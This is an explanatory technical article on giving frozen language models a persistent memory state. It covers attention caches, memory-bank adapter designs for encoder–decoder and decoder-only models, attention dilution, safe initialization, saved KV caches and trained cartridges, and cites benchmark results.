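# Adding persistent memory to a frozen language model

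## What does it mean for a language model to have a state?

A language model is a program that predicts how a passage of text continues, one piece at a time. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. A developer trains the model once, on a very large body of text, and then keeps its internal numbers fixed while people use it, so nothing a user types changes the model. Persistent memory is a store of information that outlasts the conversation that filled it and can influence later ones. Most products keep this store as written notes. Researchers have also built stores that consist only of numbers and connected them to the inside of a model without retraining it. The contents of such a store are the model's state.

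### Tokens, weights and attention

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, each vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, which are numbers set during training. The hidden states are the vectors each layer outputs, one per token, and the model computes them afresh for every input.

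Attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. From the hidden states $H$, a layer computes queries $Q = HW_Q$, keys $K = HW_K$ and values $V = HW_V$, where the three $W$ matrices are weights. It compares each token's query with the keys of that token and of all earlier ones, and the resulting scores decide how much of each value flows into the new hidden state:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

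Here $d_k$ is the length of a key vector, softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $M$ is a mask that hides later tokens. If a text contains the sentence "I like reading" and later the question "What do I like?", a query from the question should score highly against the key for "reading", so the model can use that word to answer.

The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the model adds new ones, so the software that runs the model stores them in an attention cache, often called the KV cache, instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token until the text fills the context window, which is everything the model can attend to directly at one time, including its own unfinished reply. Anthropic compares the window to a "working memory" in its developer guide *Context windows*.

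### Why the plain model is stateless

Write $x_t$ for the text that the model receives at step $t$. A frozen model, meaning one whose original weights receive no further updates, computes

$$H_t = D(x_t), \qquad \text{output}_t = \text{head}(H_t)$$

where $D$ is the stack of layers and "head" is the last step, which turns the final hidden states into predictions. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to an earlier step. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, calls such a model stateless for this reason. Once the reply is complete the system throws $H_t$ away, and the next call starts from the same weights as the last. (Decoder-only models, which include GPT-2 and most current chat models, read and write with a single stack of layers. Encoder–decoder models have one stack for reading and another for writing.)

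The companion paper, *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026), gives a simple example. A user says in session 1 that they like reading, and two sessions later asks the model what they like. The input then contains only the question. A second user who prefers football would send the same input, so the model would assign the same probability to each possible answer for both users.

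Chat assistants nevertheless follow a conversation, because the model receives the earlier messages again with each new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface through which programmers call Claude is stateless by default, so the programmer's software has to send the whole conversation with every request. A newer beta option lets Anthropic hold the conversation on its own servers, but a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it no more than an hour after its last use. Either way, the model works from text in its context window.

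A turn is one message and its reply. A session is a run of turns that share one context, such as a single chat. Eviction is the removal of old text from the context window, usually because the window is full. The remark about reading can therefore be lost when the session ends, or when the session runs so long that the remark is evicted. Researchers measure how far back a fact lies by its evidence lag, the number of turns between the statement of the fact and a question that depends on it.

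A plain language model does have a kind of state during a session. In *LiveMem*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) treat the attention cache as this state, and note that the information in it disappears once the history outgrows the context window. The model is therefore "stateless" in the sense that this information does not survive eviction or the end of the session. Their system evicts old text in chunks, oldest first, and permanently keeps only the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, in the window.

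### The two equations

A model acquires a lasting state when the system carries some numbers from one step to the next and lets them affect the computation:

$$\text{output}_t = f(x_t;\, P_{t-1})$$

$$P_t = \text{Write}(P_{t-1},\, H_t)$$

$P$ is the state. In many designs it is a memory bank, a table of vectors that the model can consult, with $n_P$ rows, each as long as a hidden state. The function $f$ is the frozen model plus a read path, through which $P$ influences the output. The semicolon in Jeong's notation shows that $P$ enters the computation separately from the text, for instance as extra keys and values in the attention step. "Write" is the write rule, which updates the state from the current input.

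In the reader's case, $P_0$ is a table of zeros. The user writes "I like reading", the model computes the hidden states $H_1$ for that sentence, and the write rule combines them with the bank to give $P_1$. When the session closes, the system discards the text, the attention cache and $H_1$, and saves $P_1$. Session 2 might be about train times, and each of its turns changes the bank again. In session 3 the system loads the latest $P$. The input is still only the question, but the football fan's bank now differs from the reader's, so the two can get different answers. The reader gets a right answer only if the write rule kept something about reading, the train times did not overwrite it, and the read path retrieves it for this question.

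Substituting the second equation into itself gives

$$P_3 = \text{Write}(\text{Write}(\text{Write}(P_0, H_1), H_2), H_3)$$

Any earlier turn can affect the model's current output, but only through $P$. Information that the write rule drops at one turn is permanently lost, and the rule selects what to keep before the question is asked.

The bank also stays the same size however long the history becomes, which puts a hard limit on what it can hold. For example, a bank with 64 rows of 768 numbers holds 49,152 numbers. The smallest GPT-2 caches a key and a value of 768 numbers each in every one of its 12 layers, or 18,432 numbers per token, so the whole bank would be smaller than the attention cache for three tokens. We shouldn't expect a bank this small to store a transcript, and Liu and colleagues explicitly do not require their state to reproduce every token.

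The symbol $x_t$ stands for different amounts of visible text in different experiments, which matters when comparing their results. In Jeong's encoder–decoder tests, the model sees only the current turn, so a fact drops out of its input as soon as the next message arrives. Liu and colleagues keep a window of recent text in the input, so their state has to carry only what has dropped out of that window. They also warn that labelling a tensor "memory" does not show that the model uses it, because if the relevant text stays visible during training, the model can learn to read the text and ignore the state. They therefore test whether the state still affects the model's answers after the evidence has left the window entirely.

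### Weights, adapter and state

The frozen model was not trained to use a memory bank, so researchers add a small set of parameters, called an adapter, to connect the memory to the model. They train the adapter once and then freeze it too, so only the state changes after that.

| | When it changes | Who shares it | After a memory reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Never, once the original training is over | All users | Same as before |
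| Adapter | During one training run, then never | All users | Same as before |
| State | At every turn, through the write rule | One user or one conversation | Back to its starting value |

Jeong uses the term "conversational learning" for the way facts accumulate in $P$ during use, although no trained parameter changes while that happens and the system computes no gradients (the numbers a training procedure uses to decide which way to adjust each parameter). "Frozen" means only that training leaves the original weights unchanged. Gradients still have to pass backwards through those weights to reach the adapter, and the builder needs access to the model's inner layers. Someone who can only send text to a commercial service cannot attach a memory bank to the model behind it.

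LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common kind of adapter. It adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so the layer uses $W + BA$ in place of $W$. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the rank is 8, then $B$ and $A$ together contain 12,288 numbers, compared with 589,824 in $W$. Adding $BA$ changes the model's behavior, and removing it restores the original model exactly.

Memory tokens work at the other end of the model. They are vectors that the system places in the input like words, though they correspond to no text. Neither device is a memory in its usual form, because both are static after training and every user gets the same numbers, as Jeong points out for LoRA and trained prefixes of this sort. They become state when a write rule recomputes them from what the user has said. One of Jeong's encoder–decoder designs does this by condensing the memory bank into a few memory tokens before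 each turn.

### Memory as text

Commercial assistants mostly rely on text memory. The system stores notes or past messages as ordinary text, searches them, and pastes what it finds into the context window, where the model reads it like any other input. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes Claude's version as of November 2026. Claude saves notes under separate topics during a chat, and the user can open, edit or delete any topic. On paid plans, Claude can also search earlier chats by retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches relevant passages and adds them to the input. For the reader in the example, such a system might save "The user likes reading" in session 1 and have it available in session 3.

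A text memory can follow the same kind of update as a memory bank. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite one note of about 2,000 tokens after each chunk of a user's history, so that $M_i = f(C_i, M_{i-1})$, where $C_i$ is the new chunk and $M_i$ is the updated note. A person can read and correct the note, and a different model could use it, whereas a memory bank is a table of numbers that is meaningful only with the model and adapter that produced it.

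Reading from the memory bank and writing to it are differentiable, meaning they use smooth arithmetic, so training can trace a wrong answer back to the write that caused it. Choosing the words of a note is not differentiable, so Jiang and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its note helps with the final question. Liu and colleagues regard retrieved text and a carried state as complementary, since a search can only start from the current question, whereas a state can give the model a rough awareness of the past before any search.

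### Benchmarks and scores

*Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee et al., 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between invented people. Language models generated the conversations and human annotators corrected them. A conversation averages 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, about sixteen times what fits in GPT-2's context window, and runs over as many as 32 sessions. Current papers use ten of the conversations. The usual test has 1,540 questions, which *AMA* (2026) divides into 841 that need a single passage, 282 that combine several, 321 about time and 96 that need outside knowledge. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reports 1,986 questions in the full set but leaves out the adversarial ones. Some papers still list 7,512 questions and histories of about 10,000 tokens, which seem to describe an earlier release.

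*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers chats between a user and an assistant. It has 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens in the short version and 1.5 million in the long one. Some questions are about facts that have since changed, and others have no answer in the history, so the right response is to say so. The users reveal things in passing. For example, a user may reveal that they bought a car by asking for help with car insurance.

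*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions and gives the system long texts (103,000 to 1.44 million tokens) piece by piece. It tests whether a system can retrieve information, understand whole books, learn a task from examples during use, such as sorting bank customers' requests into 77 categories, and drop a fact that a later statement contradicts.

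PersonaMem-v2, from Jiang and colleagues, simulates 1,000 users with more than 20,000 preferences, most of which appear only indirectly, in tasks like polishing an email. The model either writes its own reply or chooses the one that suits the user from four sensible options. Guessing in the multiple-choice format scores 25%. Its successor, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), draws on the anonymised activity of real users.

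Two scores compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Exact match is 1 if the two are the same and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision $p$, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall $r$, the share of the reference's words that the model produced, as $F1 = 2pr/(p+r)$. If the reference is "reading" and the model answers "You like reading", exact match is 0 but F1 is 0.5, because $p$ is one third and $r$ is 1. The wrong answer "reading maps" also gets an F1 of 0.5 when the reference is "reading novels".

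For this reason, several benchmarks use another language model to grade answers. Wu and colleagues found that their judge, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. Liu and colleagues use both methods to reward their model in training, checking for an exact match first and sending an answer to a judge only if it doesn't match.

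## Where can memory be connected to a model whose weights are fixed?

A frozen model can use a vector only if the vector resembles those its layers handled in pretraining, the original training run. Each layer's weights are fitted to the output of the layer below, which has a typical length and typical directions. The rows of a memory bank may have different lengths and directions.

Wind (2026), in *Prometheus Mind*, ran into this problem when trying to make a frozen Qwen3-4B, an open model with 36 layers and 4 billion weights, state a stored fact, such as a person's job. Wind first added the average of the fact's word vectors to the hidden states, which had no effect on the answers. A trained projection from fact vectors to hidden states had no effect either. When Wind replaced the hidden states near the output with fact vectors, the model repeated a single word ("Mark Mark Mark"). A fourth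 version, trained end to end, answered correctly for every fact in its training set but for none of the new ones.

Wind's working version adds one key and one value to the attention step of layer 35. The value comes from the model's own output weights, which hold one row for each token in the vocabulary. A hidden state that points along a row makes that token a likely next word, so Wind took the answer's row $w$ and stretched it to the length of a hidden state $h$, with $\alpha$ as a strength setting:

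$$v = \alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\lVert h\rVert$$

The stretching matters because this model's hidden states have a length of about 700, while the rows have a length of about 1. The model then produced the right word for 7 of 8 new facts, compared with 0 of 8 when a trained encoder supplied the value. Eight facts are too few to estimate a success rate, and the method can only supply one-token answers.

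### Storing the model's own keys and values

Another way to get suitable vectors is to keep the ones the model has already computed. Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, stored the keys and values of up to 262,000 earlier tokens outside the network. In one layer, each token's query looks up the 32 stored keys that match it best and computes a separate attention result from them. A gate $g$, a trained number between 0 and 1, then mixes this result with the ordinary one for the visible text:

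$$V = g\,V_{\text{memory}} + (1-g)\,V_{\text{text}}$$

They trained the whole model, so its weights kept changing, and the pairs it had stored earlier gradually stopped matching its newer queries.

*Augmenting Language Models with Long-Term Memory* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) solved this by freezing the model that writes to the memory. Its system, LongMem, runs text through a frozen 24-layer model with 407 million weights and stores the keys and values from layer 18. A second network of 12 layers, which starts as a copy of half of the frozen one, learns to look up these pairs and predict the next word. The store holds 65,536 pairs and drops the oldest first. In one test, a model reads up to 8,000 tokens of a story and picks the true opening of the next chapter from several candidates. LongMem scored 40.5%, compared with 18.4% for the frozen model alone and 28.7% for a version of the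 2022 method.

LongMem is only partly frozen, because its trained side network has about 150 million weights and produces the final predictions. Its store keeps one key-value pair for every token, so it is closer to a long transcript than to a condensed state. Jeong's six designs, from March 2026, use a bank of 64 rows and 1 million to 21 million trained weights.

### Six designs for an encoder–decoder model

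Jeong first tried the designs on Flan-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion weights. Its encoder turns the current message into a table $Z_t$ of $n$ vectors, one per token. At every layer, the decoder reads this table through cross-attention, with queries from its hidden states $s$ and keys and values from $Z_t$. Cross-attention is an obvious place to add memory because the decoder already uses it to read from an outside table. However, the decoder was pretrained only on tables that the encoder could produce.

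Four of the designs share one write rule:

$$A_t = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(Z_tW_Q)(P_{t-1}W_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad P_t = \gamma P_{t-1} + A_t^\top (Z_tW_V)$$

Each message token is compared with every row of the bank, and its content is divided among the rows according to how well each one matches. The decay $\gamma$ is 0.95, so after about 14 turns a row has lost half of what it held. The three $W$ matrices keep their random starting values, for reasons explained in the next section.

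If the bank starts as a table of zeros, as in the example of the user who likes reading, the rule writes the same content to every row, and the rows are still identical when the next message arrives. A bank of 64 rows would hold 64 copies of one vector for as long as it ran. To hold different content, the rows need different starting values, such as small random numbers, and a reset should restore those values rather than fill the bank with zeros.

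The prefix design condenses the bank into $m$ memory tokens and places them in front of the message $x_t$:

$$S_t = U_P P_{t-1} W_P, \qquad \tilde{Z}_t = E([S_t;\, x_t])$$

Here $U_P$ combines the 64 rows into $m$, $W_P$ adjusts each vector, and $E$ is the frozen encoder. The system discards the first $m$ output vectors and passes on the rest. The decoder therefore receives only encoder outputs, so this design respects the limit most strictly. In the paper's summary of the read rules, however, the projected rows skip the encoder and go straight to the decoder as extra entries.

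Parallel cross-attention leaves the frozen route alone and adds a second one to each decoder layer:

$$s' = s + \text{XAttn}_{\text{frozen}}(s, Z_t) + \beta\, c, \qquad c = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(sW_Q^m)(P_{t-1}W_K^m)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)P_{t-1}W_V^m$$

The adapter adds the matrices marked $m$, which are used to find the rows relevant to the current hidden state. A single trained number per layer, $\beta$, sets how much the result counts.

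The gated branch computes the same readout $c$ but replaces $\beta$ with a gate that depends on the content:

$$g = \sigma(W_g[s;\,c] + b_g), \qquad s' = s + \text{XAttn}_{\text{frozen}}(s, Z_t) + g \odot c$$

The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The memory can therefore affect the output strongly when the user asks about their hobbies and very little when they ask it to add numbers.

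Jeong's experiments approximated these two branches. The code computed the memory read once, using $Z_t$ in place of the decoder's hidden states, and appended the result to $Z_t$ as extra encoder positions. This avoids changing the decoder layers, but the readout then shares the frozen cross-attention with the message, which the parallel route was supposed to prevent. The published scores for these designs come from this approximation.

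Key–value extension adds rows to the table from the start. One trained matrix turns the bank into vectors that should look like encoder outputs, and the frozen weights of each layer $\ell$ turn these into keys and values:

$$H = P_{t-1}W_{\text{Mem}}, \qquad K^{(\ell)} = [Z_t;\,H]\,W_K^{(\ell)}, \qquad V^{(\ell)} = [Z_t;\,H]\,W_V^{(\ell)}$$

The sparse-slot design uses this read path with a different write rule. It averages the message into one vector $\bar{z}_t$, scores every row against it, and changes only the 8 best-matching rows of the 64:

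$$P_t[j] = \gamma P_{t-1}[j] + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{z}_tW_u \quad \text{for the 8 chosen rows } j$$

All other rows stay unchanged, so a stored fact fades only when a later message selects its row. The drawback is that a new message is stored weakly at first, because with $\gamma = 0.95$ it supplies only 5% of each selected row's updated content. All 8 selected rows also receive the same new vector.

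The Hebbian design has no rows. It stores associations in a square matrix $M$, 256 by 256 in the smaller experiments, and takes its name from the idea in neuroscience that connections strengthen between cells that are active together:

$$M_t = \gamma M_{t-1} + \frac{1}{n}(Z_tW_{K,H})^\top(Z_tW_{V,H}), \qquad R_t = (Z_tW_{Q,H})\,M_{t-1}, \qquad H = R_tW_{\text{Mem}}$$

If the matrix gets too large, the system scales it back to length 1. Suppose one token has written the key $k$ and the value $v$, so that $M = k^\top v$. Multiplying a later query $q$ by $M$ gives $qM = (q \cdot k)\,v$, which is the stored value scaled by how well the query matches the key. With many stored pairs, the result is the sum of all the values, each weighted by its key's match to the query, so values with similar keys blur together. The key and value in each pair come from the same token, so the matrix can connect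 "like" with "reading" only because the encoder has already mixed information from neighbouring words into each vector. The recalled vectors $H$ enter the decoder as extra rows, one for each token of the current message, regardless of how much the matrix has stored.

| Design | What holds the state | Route into Flan-T5-XL | Route into GPT-2 | New trained weights in Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
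| Prefix | Bank of rows | Tokens before the encoder | Extra keys and values | 4.2 million |
| Parallel cross-attention | Bank of rows | New branch in each decoder layer | New branch in each layer | 16.8 million |
| Key–value extension | Bank of rows | Extra decoder keys and values | Extra keys and values | 4.2 million |
| Hebbian matrix | Square matrix | Extra decoder keys and values | Extra keys and values | 1.0 million |
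| Gated branch | Bank of rows | New gated branch in each decoder layer | New gated branch in each layer | 21.0 million |
| Sparse slots | Bank of rows, 8 changed per turn | Extra decoder keys and values | Extra keys and values | 4.2 million |

### Three ways into a decoder-only model

Decoder-only models such as GPT-2 have no existing cross-attention through which to read memory, and their self-attention was trained to read only earlier tokens of the same text. Jeong keeps the write rules almost unchanged, with the hidden states $H_t$ in place of $Z_t$, and describes three ways to read the memory: extra keys and values, a new cross-attention layer, and a gated branch.

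The simplest is to present the memory as earlier text. The adapter projects the bank into keys and values and puts them in front of the model's own at each layer:

$$\tilde{K}^{(\ell)} = [P_{t-1}W_{K,\text{Mem}}^{(\ell)};\; K^{(\ell)}], \qquad \tilde{V}^{(\ell)} = [P_{t-1}W_{V,\text{Mem}}^{(\ell)};\; V^{(\ell)}]$$

Every token can attend to the memory entries, while the usual mask still hides later tokens. The prefix, key–value extension and sparse-slot designs all read memory this way. In GPT-2, the prefix and the extension differ mainly in how they write to memory, since the extension updates a separate view of the bank for each layer. The sparse-slot write also changes slightly, with each of the 8 chosen rows now gathering its own weighted mix of the message's tokens instead of receiving the same vector.

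The Hebbian design also supplies keys and values, which it computes from the recalled vectors $R_t$. Its formula is circular as written, because it builds the extra keys for every layer from hidden states that the model has only after running those layers. An implementation would need to run the message through the model once, query the matrix, and run the message again with the recalled vectors in place. The recall also has to use only the user's message, because including the answer during training would give every token information about the tokens that follow it.

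A new cross-attention layer after each frozen self-attention block gives

$$H^{(\ell)\prime} = H^{(\ell)} + \beta^{(\ell)}\,\text{XAttn}_{\text{Mem}}(H^{(\ell)}, P_{t-1})$$

and the gated branch replaces $\beta^{(\ell)}$ with the content-dependent gate from above.

Jeong's GPT-2 experiments probably used one set of matrices shared by all layers, although the formulas give each layer its own. Separate key and value matrices for 12 layers would have about 14 million weights (24 matrices of 768 by 768), but Jeong reports about 2.4 million for the prefix and the extension. That is the size of four such matrices, which would be three for writing and one for reading. The counts for the other four designs fit the same shared layout.

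Recent systems use the same few entry points. *Memorilla* (2026) puts memory tokens before the question in a frozen model and changes no layer. *ActiveMem* (2026) adds one memory vector to the keys and values of selected layers. *Peripheral Memory for LLMs* (Zhai, Meng and colleagues, 2025) queries its memory banks with the model's internal states and adds the result as a prefix, with a mask that marks its relevance. *On Memory* (2025) compares much the same options for world models, which predict how an environment will change. It tests prepending, adding, cross-attention and a low-rank change to queries and keys (discussed later under very small memories).

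Builders also have to choose which positions to give memory entries and which layers to connect them to. Many current models rotate each key according to its place in the text, but a memory row has no natural place there. *Memorilla* numbers its memory tokens as part of the input, while *Memorizing Transformers* gives retrieved entries no position at all. *Extended Mind Transformers* (2024), which uses the same kind of lookup in decoder-only models, treats the choice of positions and layers as an important part of the design. Wu, Rabe and colleagues attached their store at different depths of a 12-layer model and found that layers 6 and 9 worked slightly better than 3 and 12. In *Grafted Titans*, a blog post about a memory for a frozen Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights, msukhareva says the design's main weakness is that memory enters only at the input and may fade before it reaches the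 output.

### Who selects the memory, and how attention dilutes it

In the prefix, key–value extension and sparse-slot designs, the adapter gives the model the whole bank, and the frozen attention selects the relevant rows. Jeong calls this a delegated read. The cross-attention, gated and Hebbian designs use an explicit read, in which the adapter does the retrieval and passes the result to the model. Explicit reads usually need more trained weights, but those weights can learn what to retrieve, whereas a delegated read relies on attention patterns learned from ordinary text during pretraining.

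Delegated reads also suffer most directly from dilution. Because softmax weights sum to one, each extra entry takes a share even when it is irrelevant. Suppose one row is relevant and has an attention score of 4, while $N$ other entries have a score of 0. The relevant row receives

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4+N}$$

of the attention, where $e^4$ is about 54.6. With $N = 64$ this is 46%, and with $N = 640$ it is 8%. A larger bank can store more and still deliver less of any one fact. To bring the share back to 46%, the relevant score would have to rise from 4 to 6.3, because it must grow with the logarithm of $N$. In a frozen model the adapter cannot touch the queries, so it can raise the score only by changing the memory keys. Longer keys also score higher on questions for which they are the wrong match.

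*Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) describes the general effect, in which the largest weight softmax can produce goes to zero as the number of entries grows. It proposes multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of that number. In the example, multiplying the scores by $\ln 640 / \ln 64$ would raise the relevant row's score to 6.2 and its weight from 8% to 44%. Using this scaling inside a frozen model's own attention would change how the model processes ordinary text, but an adapter with its own softmax can use it without this problem.

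The effect is large in practice. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion weights to read a whole collection of documents and name the relevant one. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens, the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Accuracy on web search questions fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2%. Individual attention heads still ranked the right document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but too weak to use. Logarithmic scaling, together with a limit on how many documents the middle layers attend to, raised accuracy to 20.0%, about the same as a conventional search model. Their model was trained for the task rather than frozen, and a million tokens is far more than any of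 Jeong's banks, so the numbers don't carry over directly.

Dilution is not always harmful. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that if the values of the irrelevant entries lie in directions that the layer projects away, they only weaken the useful signal, and later normalisation can restore its strength. *Memorizing Transformers* and LongMem avoid dilution because each token attends only to the best 32 or 64 matches, however large the store becomes.

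Giving the memory its own softmax keeps its entries from sharing attention with the message. *TokenMem* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this on five frozen models, using passages that contradict what the models learned in pretraining. On one set of altered science questions, a 14-billion-weight Qwen model followed the passage 83.5% of the time when it came through separate cross-attention and 19.1% when a compressed version was in the prompt. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax, because the researchers trained only the cross-attention version, on contradictory passages. Without that training, the cross-attention version almost never followed the passage. On altered medical questions, a Llama model did worse with cross-attention than with the prompt (27.6% against 45.4%), and on ordinary questions the prompt version was more accurate throughout.

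With a separate softmax, the rows inside the bank still dilute one another. The weights add up to one even when no row is relevant, so the softmax always returns some mixture of rows, and the model needs $\beta$ or a gate to scale that mixture down.

### Safe startup

An untrained adapter produces noise, which could make a working model worse. Builders therefore often start one multiplier or projection in the read path at zero. With $\beta = 0$ in the cross-attention design, the memory term vanishes and the model's output is unchanged. Training then raises $\beta$ only if the memory lowers the error. The gated design instead starts with a negative $b_g$, so the gate is small but not zero. A bias of $-5$ lets through about 0.7% of the readout.

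Only one factor may start at zero. In the Hebbian design the memory reaches the decoder through two trained projections, one before and one after the matrix:

$$H = Z\,W_{Q,H}\,M\,W_{\text{Mem}}$$

Let $G$ be the gradient of the error with respect to $H$. The gradients for the two projections are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{Mem}}} = (Z\,W_{Q,H}\,M)^\top G, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{Q,H}} = Z^\top G\,W_{\text{Mem}}^\top M^\top$$

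Each projection's gradient contains the other projection as a factor, so if both start at zero, both gradients are zero and neither can learn. Jeong calls this a gradient deadlock and avoids it by starting $W_{\text{Mem}}$ at zero and $W_{Q,H}$ at small random values. The first step then changes $W_{\text{Mem}}$, and from the second step on both can learn. Neither can learn while $M$ is empty, so training examples also need some history before the question. Yu and colleagues use the same initialization in their gate, which is the product of a matrix that starts at random values and one that starts at zero.

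Zero initialization can still fail. When msukhareva set the last layer of the memory network to zero, the frozen Qwen model did not use the memory for the rest of training. One zeroed layer does not cause a deadlock by itself, so something else in the set-up was probably responsible, but the post does not identify it.

For designs that add keys and values, zeroing the projection does not quite restore the old model. The memory entries become zero vectors, so their keys are zero and their attention scores are 0. Because $e^0 = 1$, each entry still takes a share of the softmax. If one token in a message scores 4 and 20 others score 0, the first token receives 73% of the attention. Adding 64 blank memory entries reduces its share to 39%, and adding 640 reduces it to 8%.

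Jeong's measurements fit this account closely. With the state forced to zero, the prefix, extension and sparse-slot versions of Flan-T5-XL all scored 2.38 F1 points below the plain model, which scored only 6.44. When the bank grew from 64 to 640 rows, the loss grew to 4.23 points for all three. The cross-attention, gated and Hebbian versions lost 3.39 points at both sizes, and in those experiments they added one entry per token of the message, whatever the size of the memory. Jeong attributes the loss to the adapter's trained projections, but those projections only multiply zeros here. The exact agreement within each group suggests that the blank entries caused the loss. It also suggests that the prefix design ran as extra decoder entries, since blank tokens in front of the encoder would be unlikely to produce the same loss to two decimals. Restoring the old model exactly requires either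 a separate softmax whose output is multiplied by zero or memory scores that start far below zero.

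## What is learned in training, and what is written during use?

Besides the model's own weights, a memory can involve three sets of numbers: the state, the parameters that write to it, and the parameters that read from it. A builder can train any of these sets or none. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of the model's error. The choice of what to train largely determines how much computation a new session needs, because a builder who trains numbers for one text has to train again for the next.

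| Approach | What training sets | What changes during use | Cost of adding a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved attention cache | Nothing | The cache, which grows with every token | Reading the session once |
| Cartridge | The state, separately for each text | Nothing | Another training run |
| Trained reader (Jeong's designs) | The read parameters, once | The state | Reading the session once |
| Trained reader and writer | The read and write parameters, once | The state | Reading the session once |

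### Saving the attention cache

The simplest memory needs no training. When a session ends, the system writes the attention cache to disk. When the user returns, it loads the cache and appends the new message. The drawback is size. A cache holds a key and a value for every token in every layer, so each token takes

$$2 \times L \times h \times d \times b \ \text{bytes}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $h$ the number of key–value heads (attention computations that run side by side in a layer), $d$ the length of each head's vectors and $b$ the number of bytes per number. Qwen publishes these figures for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights: 36 layers, 8 heads, vectors of 128 numbers and 2 bytes per number. The product is 147,456 bytes, or about 147 KB per token. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, give about 141 MiB per 1,000 tokens for a model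 of this size, which is the same figure in binary units. A full window of 40,960 tokens takes 6 GB.

Kfir and Kfir (2026), in *KV-LTM*, propose keeping the cache of every session next to its text, and estimate the storage needed for a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with an assistant. A year of caches would take 0.34 TB with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which stores keys and values in a compressed form, and 3.6 TB with Llama-3.3-70B. By the same arithmetic, Qwen3-8B would need 1.6 TB. The text itself would take about 49 MB. Kfir and Kfir have not yet built the system, so these figures are calculations.

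The keys and values of earlier tokens never depend on later ones, so loading a session's saved keys and values and appending a question gives the same result as reading the session again, apart from rounding. The weights, the token positions and every token from the start of the input, including the system prompt, have to match. A new model version or an edited system prompt therefore makes every saved cache useless. For this reason, Kfir and Kfir keep the text as the permanent record and rebuild the cache from it when necessary.

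The saved sessions also can't simply be joined, because the model computed the cache for session 3 without seeing session 1, and both caches count positions from zero. Kfir and Kfir would run the question against each session separately, have the model combine the answers, and return to the text for questions that need several sessions. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) measures how much a cache loses when the model sees only part of the text while preparing each piece. On questions that connect two facts, Llama-3.1-8B got 95% of the cache's benefit only once 82–92% of the text was visible during preparation. That share stayed about the same for texts up to sixteen times longer.

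Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, built such a system on a MacBook with 24 GB of memory. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, re-reading a history of about 4,000 tokens delayed the first word of the reply by 15.7 seconds, while loading the saved cache delayed it by 0.58 seconds. At 32,000 tokens the delays were 172 and 1.8 seconds. Shkolnikov also rounded the cache to 4 bits per number, which cut its size by 72%. The rounding raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.0% for a DeepSeek model, and made no measurable difference for Gemma. Shkolnikov estimates that data-centre hardware reads 4,000 tokens in about 0.4 seconds, so a server would gain little at that length.

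A reloaded cache also takes up as much of the context window as the original text. At 30,000 tokens a day, a user would fill Qwen3-8B's window in less than a day and a half. Saving the cache reduces repeated processing, but it doesn't let the model use text from further back.

### Training the state for one text

*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller cache, called a cartridge, which has far fewer positions than the text has tokens. Training changes only the cartridge's keys and values, and the frozen model loads it like any other cached text.

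Eyuboglu and colleagues train a cartridge on exercises that the model generates itself, a method they call self-study. They found that training a cartridge by having the model predict the text word by word from it stored a financial report almost perfectly in 107 times less memory, but the model then did badly on other kinds of question about the report. In self-study, the model receives a passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens with a generic prompt, such as a request for a question or a summary, and writes a short exchange about the passage. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model predicts the same next words with it as with the passage in view. Because the model works through one passage at a time, the whole text can be longer than its window. The researchers made a cartridge from a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with very little written material, for an 8-billion-weight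 Llama model whose window holds 128,000 tokens.

A cartridge's starting values matter a great deal because a frozen model can use only vectors that resemble its own, which is also why Wind's fact vectors failed. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about invented patient records, cartridges reached 29.9% accuracy when they started from random numbers, 51.3% when they started from the cache of randomly chosen words, and 55.3% when they started from the cache of the text's opening.

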